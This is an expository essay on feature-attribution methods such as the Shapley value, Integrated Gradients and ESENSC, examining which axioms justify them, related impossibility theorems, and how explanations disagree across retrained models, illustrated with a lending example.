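The formulas for methods that work backwards through a network mostly describe one step between adjacent layers, so they can fail for a whole network, as DeepLIFT's does. Deep SHAP, which applies the Shapley value layer by layer, is assigned the equal-split formula, but Sundararajan and Najmi give a counterexample. If a network computes x1x2x3 by first multiplying x1 and x2, then at (1, 1, 1) with a zero baseline Deep SHAP gives 1/4 each to x1 and x2, and 1/2 to x3. If the network multiplies x2 and x3 first, x1 gets the 1/2 instead. The Shapley value for the whole function gives each feature 1/3.

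Deng and colleagues tested seven of the fourteen formulas on handwritten digits. For a small network with sigmoid activations, the average error was at most 2.69% with only first- and second-order Taylor terms. But they chose each baseline by adding random noise to the input, and a low-order approximation works best over short distances. The test supports the algebra, but it gives little evidence of how many terms an explanation would need with a distant baseline such as a black image.

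### What remains open once v is fixed

A defender of the sharing-rule view can reply that a user who has settled on v must still choose a rule. For (x1 + x2)³ at (2, 1) with a zero baseline, IG gives scores of 18 and 9, while the Shapley value gives 17 and 10.

Changing the baseline can have a much larger effect. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest that an explanation for a rejected applicant could use a baseline that matches the applicant on features that cannot change, such as age. If feature 1 is one of these, the baseline becomes (2, 0), and the Shapley value and IG both give 0 to feature 1 and 19 to feature 2. But the baseline doesn't always matter more than the sharing rule. For x1^100·x2, with the baseline unchanged, switching from the Shapley value to IG moves almost half of the output from one feature to the other.

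The choice of v also affects how much the sharing rule matters. For the additive model x1 + x2, the baseline and marginal versions have no joint dividend, so every rule that satisfies completeness, linearity and the null feature criterion gives the same scores. If the features are standard normal with correlation ρ, the conditional version produces a joint dividend of −ρ(x1 + x2), and the rules disagree. A user who chooses the conditional version to respect the data therefore has more reason to worry about the sharing rule.

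A sharing rule can sometimes correct a poor v, so Il Idrissi and colleagues' warning that it cannot is also too strong. In Gevaert and Saeys's example, where the model is x1, a random-order rule that always counts feature 1 first gives the unused feature 2 a score of 0, while the opposite order gives it ρ. Choosing the right order requires knowing in advance which feature the model uses. Proportional marginal effects remove the unwanted credit without this knowledge, but they do not satisfy linearity.

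For IG, v and the sharing rule cannot be separated, because IG depends on the model's behaviour along the path, which the group values do not determine. With a black baseline, IG runs an image model on dimmed copies of the whole picture, while the Shapley value runs it on mixtures of black and original pixels. Sundararajan and Najmi consider these mixtures less realistic. Someone choosing between the two methods is therefore also choosing how to define an absent feature.

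## Whether the shared criteria suit models

Once the lender has chosen a game v, the case for a particular sharing rule depends on the criteria. Most lists include completeness, linearity, the null feature criterion and symmetry, which game theorists and economists wrote for people dividing money. People have claims on the money, can refuse a bad deal and may resent unequal treatment, but none of this is true of features such as salary and debts. Each criterion therefore needs a separate defence as a requirement on explanations.

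The null feature criterion is easier to defend for features than for people. People sometimes share costs regardless of who causes them, as when postal services charge the same for rural and urban letters although rural delivery costs more. Hiraki, Ishihara and colleagues (2026), in *A Polynomial-Time Axiomatic Alternative to SHAP for Feature Attribution*, add that a group might, out of generosity, give a small share of a large surplus to a member who contributed nothing. Generosity is no reason to credit a feature, and a score for an input that the model ignores can mislead. The main exceptions are causal methods and conditional value functions, which can credit such an input for its relation to other features. The other three criteria are more controversial.

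### Linearity

Linearity is useful in accounting because it makes people's shares the same whether they split the rent and electricity bills separately or together. For models, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn add that if a model's outputs double, its scores should double too. Linearity also saves work, because software can score each tree in a forest separately and add up the results.

*Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* objects that linear scores can rank features badly. Its test adds the features one at a time, from the highest score to the lowest, and sums the values of v after each addition. This sum, the inclusion AUC, is large when the features that raise the output most come first.

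The paper proves that, with three or more players, the Shapley value cannot reliably find the best order. The possible orders fall into at least two classes. For any game and any class, some change to the game puts all the best orders in that class without changing any Shapley value.

| Group | {1} | {2} | {3} | {1, 2} | {1, 3} | {2, 3} | {1, 2, 3} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game A | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
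| Game B | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

Every player has a Shapley value of 1 in both games. In game A, the best orders are (1, 2, 3) and (3, 2, 1), with a sum of 7. In game B, the best orders are (2, 1, 3) and (3, 1, 2), which are the worst orders in game A.

The paper attributes the problem to linearity. A linear rule that turns 2^n group values into n scores gives all zeros to a large family of games, and adding any of these games to v leaves the scores unchanged. The paper also gives two four-player games in which the Shapley values produce the best order. When the games are added together, their Shapley values also add, but the summed values produce the worst possible order.

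As an alternative, the paper proposes *p-norm attribution*. It chooses a constant b and scores x_i to minimise

Σ |v(S) − b − Σ x_i|^p,

where the outer sum runs over all groups S and the inner sum over the members of S. A larger p puts more weight on the largest errors, and the limiting version, p = ∞, minimises the largest error alone. For every p above 1, the method satisfies symmetry, the dummy criterion and Weber's monotonicity. With more than two features, it is linear only when p = 2, which gives the Banzhaf value. It does not satisfy completeness.

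The *egalitarian least core* keeps completeness but gives up linearity. A group has a complaint if it achieves more alone than its members' scores add up to. The rule minimizes the largest complaint and breaks ties by choosing the scores with the smallest sum of squares. In the two-feature example, no group has a complaint as long as feature 1 gets at least 4 and feature 2 at least 3, so the rule gives each 5½. Feature 2 therefore gets 2½ of the disputed 4, but it would get only 2 if the model were x1²x2 alone. Without linearity, the division of one effect can depend on the rest of the model. The idea of a complaint also comes from bargaining, where a dissatisfied group can leave.

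The theorem is weaker evidence against linearity than it looks, because the nonlinear methods can fail in the same way. In games A and B, scoring every player 1 gives four groups the wrong value, each off by 1. These errors sum to zero over all the groups and over the groups that contain any one player. This is the condition for the best fit at every finite p above 1, so all of these methods give both games the same scores. Any practical rule that reduces seven group values to three scores will fail to distinguish some games.

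The experiments are more persuasive. They compared six nonlinear methods with 11 linear ones, including the Shapley value, on small boosted-tree models for 12 datasets. The best nonlinear method beat the best linear method on ten datasets, though by less than 2% on six of them. The cleanest test of linearity is between the 5-norm method and the Banzhaf value, which differ only in the exponent p, and the 5-norm method won on 11 of the 12 datasets. But the inclusion AUC scores methods on how well they find features that raise the output, which is a different task from telling a rejected applicant how much each feature contributed.

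### Symmetry

Treating people equally can be a moral requirement, but the usual argument for treating two features equally is that nothing in v distinguishes them, so any unequal division of credit would be arbitrary. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, reply that users often know which features cause which, and that v leaves this information out.

Suppose x1 causes x2, both are standard normal with correlation 0.8, and the model outputs x2. At the input (1, 1), the conditional value function v is 0.8 for feature 1 alone, 1 for feature 2 alone, and 1 for both, so the Shapley values are 0.4 and 0.6. If x1 determined x2 completely, the two features would be interchangeable in v, and symmetry would require equal scores. Frye and colleagues think a user might reasonably want to give all the credit to the cause.

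They therefore use random-order values, with the order reflecting causal knowledge. The *distal* version puts causes before their effects and gives scores of 0.8 and 0.2 in the example. The *proximate* version puts effects first and gives 0 and 1. Users who know only that one feature is a cause of the others can put it first and treat all orders of the rest as equally likely, so they don't need a full causal graph.

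Frye and colleagues trained a network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. They put age, sex, native country and race before the other eight features, such as education and marital status. Sex had a fairly small symmetric score but the largest asymmetric one, about 3 percentage points of the model's accuracy. Sex helps predict marital status, occupation and working hours, so the asymmetric score credits it with information that the symmetric score divides among them.

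Frye and colleagues state that their family of rules "uniquely" satisfies completeness, linearity and the null feature criterion, and the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) repeats this. The claim is too strong unless Weber's monotonicity criterion is added, which excludes rules like the one that produced the absurd scores of 104 and −93.

Kelen, Petreczky and colleagues (2023) raise a more serious objection in *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis*. They analyse how the scores divide variance and find several cases where dropping symmetry gives counterintuitive attributions and arguably the wrong root cause. One difficulty appears in the lender's two-feature example, where putting feature 1 first gives scores of 4 and 7 because the last feature added gets the whole joint effect. A causes-first order therefore credits a cause for information it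 shares with its effects, but gives it no part of a joint effect that the model actually computes. A user who wants the first result without the second has to treat shared information and joint effects separately, which a single ordering cannot do.

### Completeness

The shares of a bill must add up to the total because someone has to pay the whole amount. There is no similar reason why the scores for a prediction can't add up to only three quarters of it. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn defend completeness, the requirement that the scores add up to the whole prediction, by arguing that it gives a score's size and sign a meaning, so that a score of −3 means the feature lowered the output by 3.

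*WeightedSHAP* argues that requiring completeness can make the ranking of features worse. The method calculates a feature's average contribution to groups of each size. Completeness requires a semivalue to weight every size equally, as the Shapley value does, but contributions to groups of some sizes may be more informative than others.

The paper judges a ranking by how closely the top-ranked features alone recover the prediction. In one of its settings, the model is 1.5x1 + x2 and the features are standard normal with correlation 0.6. At the input (1, −2), the output is −0.5. Someone who knew only x1 would expect 2.1, an error of 2.6, and someone who knew only x2 would expect −3.8, an error of 3.3. So x1 alone recovers the prediction more closely, but the Shapley values are 2.7 for x1 and −3.2 for x2, which ranks x2 first by absolute value.

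Scoring each feature only by its contribution when added last gives 3.3 and −2.6, which is the right order by this measure. This always works with two features, because a feature's contribution when added last is the error that remains when only the other feature is known. However, the scores sum to 0.7 instead of −0.5, so they don't satisfy completeness.

But the example shows how narrow the measure is. It only compares how well each feature alone recovers the prediction, and here both do so poorly. Someone who knew neither feature would predict the average output, 0, and be wrong by only 0.5.

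WeightedSHAP learns the weight for each group size from data. On several real datasets, its top-ranked features recovered the predictions better than the Shapley value's top-ranked features did. This supports dropping completeness when the aim is a short list of features, but the learned scores no longer divide up the prediction.

Il Idrissi and colleagues take the opposite view in a section titled "Efficiency is all you need". They suggest that SHAP became popular mainly because it breaks a prediction into parts, and much less because of how it aggregates group values. In their procedure, a user picks a quantity worth explaining, then a value function that equals this quantity when all the features are present, and only then a complete sharing rule.

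Completeness alone excludes very little. It allows a rule that gives the whole output to whichever feature comes first alphabetically, and one that divides the output equally among all features, whether or not the model uses them. The two families of rules that Il Idrissi and colleagues recommend, the random-order values and the Harsanyi set, are also linear and give nothing to null features. So in practice they hold that completeness must be combined with other criteria, and that users can do without symmetry.

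### Five criteria that select a cheaper method

ESENSC, the low-cost method that Hiraki and colleagues propose, shows what happens when someone changes the list and proves a new uniqueness theorem. For each feature i, it looks at the contribution the feature makes when added first and the one it makes when added last, and takes their midpoint:

b_i = ½[v({i}) − v(∅) + v(N) − v(N without i)].

The midpoints usually don't add up to the total. ESENSC divides the remainder equally among the *active* features, those with at least one nonzero contribution out of the two. All other features get 0. For n features, the method needs only 2n + 2 group values. With 30 features that is 62, whereas calculating Shapley values exactly for an arbitrary game needs more than a billion.

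Two of its five criteria are completeness and the null feature criterion. The other three are:

- *Restricted differential marginality*: take two features and two games with the same active features, where both of the chosen features are active. If the difference between the two features' contributions to every group is the same in both games, the difference between their scores must be the same too.
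- *Pairwise interaction splitting*: if no effect needs more than two features, each pair's effect is split equally between its members.
- *Information parsimony*: the rule must use as little of the game as possible. With four or more features, this leaves only the values of the empty group, single features, groups missing one feature and the full set.

Two cases help explain why only ESENSC remains. If a feature is inactive, some other game has the same visible values and the feature is truly null there, so it must get 0. If the midpoints add up to the total, some game whose effects each involve only one or two features has the same visible values, and pairwise interaction splitting gives every feature its midpoint.

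Subtracting the remainder from the value of the full set and from the value of every group missing one feature turns any other game into one whose midpoints add up to its total. The midpoints themselves don't change. Restricted differential marginality then implies that, in the original game, each active feature gets its midpoint plus the same constant, which completeness determines.

Hiraki and colleagues also prove that no criterion is redundant, by giving five other rules that each break exactly one criterion. The table shows these rules' scores for the model x1x2x3 + x4, with an unused fifth feature, a zero baseline and every input equal to 1.

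| Rule | Criterion it breaks | Features 1, 2, 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESENSC | None of the five | 0.375 each | 0.875 | 0 |
| Midpoints only | Completeness | 0.5 each | 1 | 0 |
| Remainder split among all features | Null feature | 0.4 each | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| Remainder split in proportion to the features' numbers | Restricted differential marginality | 0.45, 0.4, 0.35 | 0.8 | 0 |
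| Total split equally among active features | Pairwise interaction splitting | 0.5 each | 0.5 | 0 |
| Shapley value | Information parsimony | 0.333 each | 1 | 0 |

ESENSC and SHAP agree when no effect involves more than two features, so they differ in the table only because of the three-feature effect. Feature 4 adds exactly 1 to every group, but ESENSC violates the dummy criterion by giving it 0.875, which includes a share of a remainder that the other features created. ESENSC also violates linearity, because it matches SHAP when it scores the terms x1x2x3 and x4 separately but not together.

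Inactive features cause larger errors. In the model x1x2(1 − x3) + x4, again with every input equal to 1, features 1 and 2 change nothing when added first or last, so ESENSC gives them 0, although their Shapley values are 1/6 each. Hiraki and colleagues accept such false zeros as a consequence of limited computation and do not defend them as fair.

The theorem also doesn't cover every case. If a model outputs 1 when at least two of its four features are present, no feature is active, so ESENSC is undefined. No other rule could cover this model and meet the five criteria for every game, because each feature would have to get 0 while completeness requires a total of 1. With three features, the visible values include every group, so information parsimony excludes nothing and the Shapley value also meets all five criteria. The two rules disagree on x1x2(1 − x3), where ESENSC gives three zeros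 and the Shapley value gives 1/6, 1/6 and −1/3.

Hiraki and colleagues measured the differences on California house prices, using a neural network and boosted trees. They started with eight features and added random ones, up to 16 for the comparison with exact SHAP and up to 512 for timing. ESENSC's average deviation from exact SHAP was small. It was similar to that of Permutation SHAP, a common sampling method, and clearly smaller than that of the regression-based Kernel SHAP. For the boosted trees, ESENSC also compared well with TreeSHAP, SHAP's version for tree models. ESENSC's running time grew roughly in proportion to the number of features.

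The added features were pure noise, so any sensible method should give them scores close to 0. These scores lower the average deviation, and Hiraki and colleagues acknowledge that their measure depends on the number of features. The comparison also uses SHAP as the correct answer. If SHAP is correct, ESENSC is a useful approximation and needs no criteria of its own, but if ESENSC's criteria justify it independently, its closeness to SHAP is not evidence of quality.

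The Shapley value meets four of the five criteria, and the theorem selects ESENSC over it only because of information parsimony. That criterion reflects how much computation a method needs, which matters to someone scoring thousands of applicants, but it doesn't measure whether the scores describe the model well. In a closely related result from classical game theory, the Shapley value is singled out by completeness, the null feature criterion, and differential marginality without the restriction to active features.

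### Cost-sharing rules that cannot have everything

Economists have known for decades that attractive criteria can conflict. Friedman and Moulin (1995), in *Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus*, which appeared in a journal in 1999, considered cost-sharing methods that are additive in the cost function and meet the dummy criterion. They examined four further criteria:

- *Scale invariance*: the shares don't depend on the units of measurement.
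- *Demand monotonicity*: nobody pays less by demanding more.
- *Average cost pricing*: when the goods are all of the same kind, everyone pays the same price per unit. This is the proportionality criterion that helps to single out Integrated Gradients (IG).
- *Upper bound*: when the goods are all of the same kind, there is a natural cap on each person's share.

No method satisfies more than two of these four criteria. Only three of the six possible pairs are compatible, and each characterises a different method or family of methods. The three are the random-order family, which includes the Shapley value; the Aumann–Shapley method, which is IG; and *serial cost sharing*, which raises all demands at the same speed until each is met. The last column gives the scores for (x1 + x2)³ at (2, 1).

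| Method | Criteria it meets | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| Random-order values, such as the Shapley value | Scale invariance, demand monotonicity | 17 and 10 for the Shapley value |
| Serial cost sharing | Demand monotonicity, upper bound | 23 and 4 |
| Aumann–Shapley | Scale invariance, average cost pricing | 18 and 9 |

Serial cost sharing first raises both features to 1, which brings the output to 8 and gives each feature 4. Feature 1 then rises alone and gets the remaining 19, for a total of 23. If we record feature 1 in units twice as large, both features reach their final values together and the scores become 18 and 9, so the method isn't scale invariant.

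IG fails demand monotonicity on the model min(x1, x2) with a zero baseline and x2 = 3. When x1 rises from 1 to 4, the output rises from 1 to 3, but IG's score for feature 1 falls from 1 to 0. The Shapley value of feature 1 rises from ½ to 1½. A lender whose model never penalises a higher salary might find IG's behaviour hard to explain to an applicant. The lender might also dislike the Shapley value, because it can give the two features in (x1 + x2)³ different scores per unit.

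Friedman and Moulin's result concerns costs that do not fall as demand grows, so it doesn't automatically apply to models whose outputs can fall as an input grows. But it shows that a uniqueness theorem for one method doesn't rule out equally good theorems for other methods.

### How to test a list of criteria

The first check is whether any method meets the whole list of criteria. The conflict between missingness and full symmetry in SHAP's properties went unnoticed for years, although a model with two features is enough to reveal it. Small models can also help find redundant criteria. For each independent criterion, we can look at the scores from a method that breaks only that one, as in the table for ESENSC, to see what the criterion contributes and whether its absence would matter to anyone.

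Whether the criteria single out one method depends as much on the range of models they must hold for as on their wording. Requiring a criterion to hold for more models makes uniqueness easier to prove, but the extra models may be ones nobody would use, or no method may satisfy all the criteria. With a narrower range, more than one method may satisfy them. A lender should therefore check that the theorem covers the kind of model it runs, including any jumps or kinks.

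It is hard to tell whether someone chose a criterion because it leads to a favoured method. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give several lists of criteria that each single out integrated gradients (IG), so the existence of such a list is weak evidence for a method. A useful test is whether someone who had never seen the method's formula would ask for the criterion.

One version of the ESENSC paper fails this test. It replaces pairwise interaction splitting with a requirement that every feature get its midpoint whenever the midpoints add up to the total, which copies part of ESENSC's formula. Pairwise interaction splitting is better because a reader can judge an equal split of a two-feature effect without knowing about midpoints. For example, someone who prefers IG's unequal split of x1²x2 would immediately reject the requirement to split equally.

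## Whether a uniquely selected method answers users' questions

Suppose the lender's method gives a rejected applicant's salary a score of 3. If the method satisfies completeness, the 3 is salary's share of the difference between the model's output for the applicant and its output at the baseline. If the method also meets the null feature criterion in its model form, the model must use salary somewhere, because an unused feature would have scored 0. But applicants usually want to know other things, such as whether a slightly higher salary would have helped. A method can meet all the usual criteria without answering that question.

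### The same score for opposite behaviour

The four models below depend only on salary. The baseline salary is 0, the applicant's salary is 2, and each model's output changes linearly between the listed points.

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1.5 | Output at 2 | Output at 2.5 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 3 |
| B | 0 | 3.5 | 3 | 2.5 | 3 |
| C | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
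| D | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

A small rise in salary helps under model A, hurts under model B and makes no difference under model C, yet salary scores 3 in all three. Under model D a small rise helps, but salary scores 0. Every method that satisfies completeness and the null feature criterion gives these scores, including nonlinear methods.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, proved a general result of this kind for methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients (IG). A method is complete if its scores add up to F(x) − E[F(X)], the output minus its average over a chosen distribution of baselines. It is linear, in their sense, if each feature in a model of the form f_1(x_1) + … + f_n(x_n) gets the score that its own function would get alone. In such a model, a method with both properties gives feature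 j a score of f_j(x_j) − E[f_j(X_j)].

Ordinary linearity would be too weak for the theorem. A method could give feature 1 the model's slope at the input as its score and give feature 2 the rest of the total. This method is complete and linear in the ordinary sense, and feature 1's score is exactly what the applicant wants to know. The special version of linearity excludes this method because it also partly enforces the null feature criterion.

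In the theorem, a user applies a rule to the scores alone to answer a yes-or-no question about the model's behaviour near the input, such as whether the output rises with salary. The rule's sensitivity is its probability of answering yes when the output does rise, and its specificity is its probability of answering no when it doesn't, each measured on the least favourable model. A user who ignores the scores and says yes with probability p has a sensitivity of p and a specificity of 1 − p, which sum to 1. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that no rule based on complete and linear scores can guarantee a higher sum if the class of possible models is moderately rich.

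Moderately rich means, roughly, that the class includes models with either behaviour near the input and enough freedom to take other values further away. Neural networks easily meet this condition. The proof uses this freedom to build two models, one for each answer, with identical scores. Each model starts as a sum of one-feature functions f_j that behaves as required near the input. Raising or lowering f_j far from the input changes the average E[f_j(X_j)] without affecting the nearby behaviour, so feature j can be given any score, and the two models can be given the same scores. The user's rule then returns yes with the same probability p for both models, so it is right with probability p for one and 1 − p for the other.

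The construction requires some baselines outside the neighbourhood that the question is about. If every baseline were within a tiny distance of the input, the scores would depend only on the model's behaviour nearby. The result also depends on the class of models. In a logistic regression, raising a feature either always increases the output or always decreases it, so the sign of the feature's IG score, together with whether the feature is above or below its baseline value, shows whether raising it further would help.

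This theorem assumes a method that satisfies completeness and linearity, as SHAP and IG do, and shows that these properties do not guarantee correct answers to certain questions. Some later papers misreport it as a conflict between criteria. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) write in *The Attribution Impossibility* that Bilodeau and colleagues proved that completeness and linearity cannot coexist. Sarpong and Commey describe the result as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements, which makes disagreement between methods unavoidable.

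### Recourse and spurious features

Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to two common uses of attributions. The first is algorithmic recourse, telling people how to change their inputs to get a better outcome. An applicant who reads the score of 3 as advice to earn more would benefit under one of models A and B and lose under the other.

The second use is finding spurious features, which a model should not rely on, such as a hospital's mark in the corner of an X-ray. Near the input, a feature with a large score may have no effect on the output, as in model C, and a feature with a score of zero may still affect it, as in model D. An auditor who clears a feature because it scored zero on one input could therefore be wrong about how the model behaves near that input.

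The theorem covers the worst case and doesn't measure how often it occurs in trained models. Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on eight datasets. They conclude that once the user has defined the task, running the model repeatedly can outperform many attribution methods that are more complex.

*Feature salience* (2026) also tests how attribution methods handle spurious features, using images with watermarks. The watermark helped predict the correct answer in one setting but not in another. A method that detects what a model has learned to rely on should score the watermark much higher in the first setting, but the difference between settings explained at most 3% of the variation in the watermark's relative importance. How much the watermark stood out mattered far more. When the researchers inverted the colour encoding, so that the watermark's pixels had low values instead of high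 ones, most methods scored the watermark's area lower in images with watermarks than in images without them, instead of higher. Methods that multiply a slope by the distance from a baseline of zero would be expected to do this, because pixels with low values are close to that baseline.

### Equally good models that rank features differently

So far we have assumed a single, unchanging model, but lenders retrain their models, and a new model can be just as accurate while relying on different features. Suppose income and the debt-to-income ratio are strongly correlated and equally useful for predicting default. One training run may produce a model that relies mostly on income, and another may produce one that relies mostly on the ratio. Exact Shapley values will rank income above the ratio for the first model and below it for the second, and both rankings will be correct.

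Caraker and colleagues turned this into an impossibility theorem about rankings of features by overall importance, such as the average absolute SHAP value across a dataset. They define three properties:

- A ranking is *faithful* to a model if it puts feature j above feature k whenever j has the higher score in that model.
- It is *stable* if it is the same for every model in the class.
- It is *complete* if it decides every pair of features. This has nothing to do with scores adding up to the output.

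The theorem assumes that for any two features in a correlated group, the class contains a model that scores the first higher and another that scores the second higher. No ranking can then be faithful, stable and complete. A complete ranking must put one feature above the other, say income above the ratio. A stable ranking keeps that order for every model, including the one that scores the ratio higher, so it is not faithful to that model.

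The argument is short, and its conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumption. Caraker and colleagues justify the assumption by symmetry. If two features play interchangeable roles in the data, swapping them inside a model gives another model with the same expected accuracy and the two features' scores reversed. Any model class that allows such swaps therefore contains models that rank the two features in opposite orders, unless their scores are always equal.

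Under the definitions above, faithfulness and stability conflict even without completeness. Faithfulness to one model requires ranking income first, and faithfulness to the other requires ranking the ratio first, so no fixed ranking can be faithful to both. A tie would be unfaithful too, because neither model scores the features equally. Giving up completeness helps only if we also weaken faithfulness, so that a ranking may leave features unordered but must never contradict a model's order. Caraker and colleagues use this weaker version when they measure how unfaithful a ranking is.

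They checked the theorem in Lean, a program that verifies every step of a formal proof. The project contains 305 theorems and lemmas and 16 axioms, but the main theorem uses none of the axioms and assumes only that the models disagree. The check also exposed two contradictions in an early version of the axioms. Experiments are still needed to determine whether real models disagree in this way.

Caraker and colleagues trained 20 boosted-tree models, each with a different random seed, on each of 77 public datasets. In 68% of the datasets, at least one pair of correlated features had a *flip rate* above 10%, meaning that more than a tenth of the models ranked the two features in the opposite order from the majority. This happened in 35% of the datasets with fewer than 20 features and in 93% of those with 20 or more.

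Correlation alone is not enough to cause a flip. In data from Lending Club, an American lending company, an applicant's age and length of credit history had a correlation of 0.86, but age was about three times as important and every model ranked the two in the same order. In a breast cancer dataset, two measurements of tumour size had a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance, and their flip rate was 48%.

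Caraker and colleagues simulated a problem that closely resembles the lender's. They generated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated income features, such as salary and bonus, and trained 25 models. Of the 6,602 applicants who were denied, 43% would have received a different main reason for the denial depending on which model the lender used.

### What averaging over models gives up

Caraker and colleagues propose a remedy called DASH. It trains many models, calculates each feature's average absolute SHAP value in every model, and then averages these values over the models. Features that are equally important across training runs end up with nearly equal scores, and DASH reports them as tied. The lender can keep using its original model for predictions.

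Keeping the flip rate below 5% takes about 2.71σ²/Δ² models, where Δ is the average gap between two features' scores and σ is the standard deviation of that gap from model to model, so features with closer scores need more models. On synthetic data, 25 models reduced the flip rate within correlated groups to below 1% in one experiment and to between 3% and 4% in another. The two tumour measurements still had a flip rate of 30% with 25 models, and by the formula they need about 120. Caraker and colleagues report a flip rate of zero with 50 models, but they had trained only 50, so there may have been no second average to compare with the first.

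Averaging scores across models shows which features matter to models of this kind, but a rejected applicant was turned down by one particular model. If that model relied on income, a tie between income and the debt-to-income ratio in the averaged scores reflects the other models as much as the one that made the decision. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge this difference and suggest that someone debugging a deployed model should also report that model's own scores, with a warning that they may change if the model is retrained.

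They are less careful about fairness audits, whose conclusions they compare to a coin flip when a stand-in for a protected characteristic is correlated with an equally important feature. The comparison is true of the result an auditor should expect before the model is trained or after it is retrained, but not of an audit of the finished model, because that model either relies on the stand-in or does not.

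### Why explanations disagree

The data scientists whom Krishna and colleagues interviewed often saw explanations conflict, but a conflict can have several causes that call for different responses.

Some conflicts come from different sharing rules, such as the Shapley value's equal split of x1²x2 and IG's unequal one. More computing power cannot resolve these conflicts, because each method's attributions are correct by its own criteria.

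Other conflicts come from the baseline. Sarpong and Commey cite an example in which the signs of most features' IG scores could differ between a baseline of zeros and one of average values, even though the model, input and criteria were the same. They regard this as correct behaviour, since scores computed with different baselines answer different questions. They see a fault only if researchers leave the baseline unstated or present scores that depend on it as canonical. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of models that detect floods in satellite radar images, also distinguishes disagreement between methods from disagreement within one method when its settings change. It examines how the choice of replacement values affects the scores.

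Estimation error is another cause. Kernel SHAP, for example, estimates Shapley values from samples, so rerunning it on the same model can change its scores. Caraker and colleagues compared this effect with that of retraining, using small neural networks and all 435 pairs of features in the breast cancer data.

| What changed between the 20 runs | Pairs with a flip rate above 10% |
|---|---|
| Random sample of 50 background cases, same network | 11% |
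| Random sample of 200 background cases, same network | 4% |
| The trained network | 87% |

The background cases serve as baselines, so the first two rows combine sampling error with small changes in the baseline. Larger samples reduce both, but not the much larger effect in the last row, because retraining changes the model being explained.

Some of the instability that Caraker and colleagues report also comes from averaging scores over different patients, which can look like disagreement between models. In their main experiment on the breast cancer data, they scored each boosted-tree model on a different set of test cases. When they used the same test cases for every model, the number of unstable pairs fell from 162 to 102.

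A different attribution method would not remove the effect of retraining either. Caraker and colleagues also tried permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values and measures how much worse the model performs. It was unstable for 91% of the pairs, compared with 41% for SHAP in the same comparison, and nearly all the pairs that were unstable under SHAP were also unstable under permutation importance. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compares models that make the same predictions, so differences in predictions cannot cause this kind of disagreement.

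In this group, a debate about criteria could therefore resolve only conflicts between exact Shapley values and exact IG scores for the same model and baseline. A user who sees two explanations conflict should first check that both are for the same model, baseline and cases, and then repeat each calculation with larger samples.

### Asking the question directly

A defender of SHAP or IG can reply that these theorems show the methods failing at tasks they were not built for. The scores divide the difference between two outputs among the features, and in models A to D they correctly give how much the output changed between the baseline salary and the applicant's. For a model that is a sum of one-feature functions, each score is also exactly how much the output would fall if that feature returned to a fixed baseline.

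This argument defends the methods well, but not many of their uses. It also weakens the practical case for completeness. The gradient at the input does not satisfy completeness, but it shows whether a small enough increase in salary helps. Its scores would be 1, −1, 0 and 1 for models A to D. Scores that satisfy completeness can miss what happens near the input because completeness ties them to a distant baseline.

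When the question is this specific, the user can often answer it by running the model. To find out whether raising salary from 2 to 2.5 would help, the lender can run the model at 2.5 and compare the outputs. This one extra run distinguishes model A from model B, which no method that satisfies completeness and the null feature criterion can do from its scores. If the question concerns a whole neighbourhood, the lender can run the model at random points inside it. If a rise in salary would hurt at 5% or more of the points in the neighbourhood, the chance that 90 random checks all miss this is at most 0.95^90, or just under 1%. That many checks take about as much computation as a typical IG calculation.

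Direct checks also have limits. They can miss behaviour confined to a very small region, and the lender has to decide which changes are realistic. A person who takes a better-paid job may also take on a larger mortgage, so changing salary alone may test a case that would never occur. Checking one feature at a time will not reveal that two changes work only in combination. But these limits come from choices about what to ask, which the lender has to make anyway before giving advice.

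Researchers can also test whether attribution scores are good enough for a particular purpose. Sarpong and Commey describe a test for text classifiers in which researchers plant a shortcut in the training data, such as a word that always appears with one label. After confirming that the trained model uses the shortcut, they check whether an attribution method ranks that word near the top. This test has a known correct answer, unlike a comparison with what people consider important.

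*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (October 2026) shows how much SHAP's accuracy can depend on the task. It applies SHAP to features that a sparse autoencoder extracts from a language model's internal activity, then compares the scores with measured causal effects. Accuracy is the probability that a truly affected feature ranks above an unaffected one, so 0.5 is chance. SHAP reached 0.79 when the edits inserted sentiment, but only 0.52 and 0.51 in two tests where they deleted it. Yet a readout of the model registered the deletion correctly in 77% of cases. The paper suggests that a deletion spreads its effect over many features, changing each too little to detect.

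The same experiments compared scores for individual inputs with scores averaged over many inputs. The individual scores were better at showing the direction of a feature's effect. They were also better at showing which features matter most, but this advantage disappeared once the comparison accounted for which features were active. Even within one method, the better version depends on what the user wants to learn.

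### Advice for using and reporting scores

In their July 2026 survey, Sarpong and Commey offer a ten-item reporting checklist for studies that use attributions. They ask researchers to state the choices that attribution scores depend on, which the survey groups under five headings: the value function, the baseline, the path, the distribution of altered inputs, and the rule by which a layer-by-layer method passes scores back through a network. The choices to report depend on the method. For example, an IG study needs to report the path, and a LIME study needs to report how it altered the inputs. Because measures of explanation quality often conflict, Sarpong and Commey also advise using several and reporting where the measures disagree.

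The checklist makes scores easier to reproduce and compare, but a fully documented score can still be unsuited to the user's task. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users first define the task concretely. For the lender, "explain this decision" is too vague, but "Would an extra £5,000 of salary have changed this decision?" can be answered by running the model once.

For correlated features, Caraker and colleagues recommend a series of checks that become more expensive only when necessary:

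1. Group the features whose correlations exceed 0.5 in absolute value.
2. Train five models and calculate the average gap between the scores of each pair in a group.
3. If the gap is less than 1.96 times its standard error, treat the order as unreliable and average over at least 25 models.
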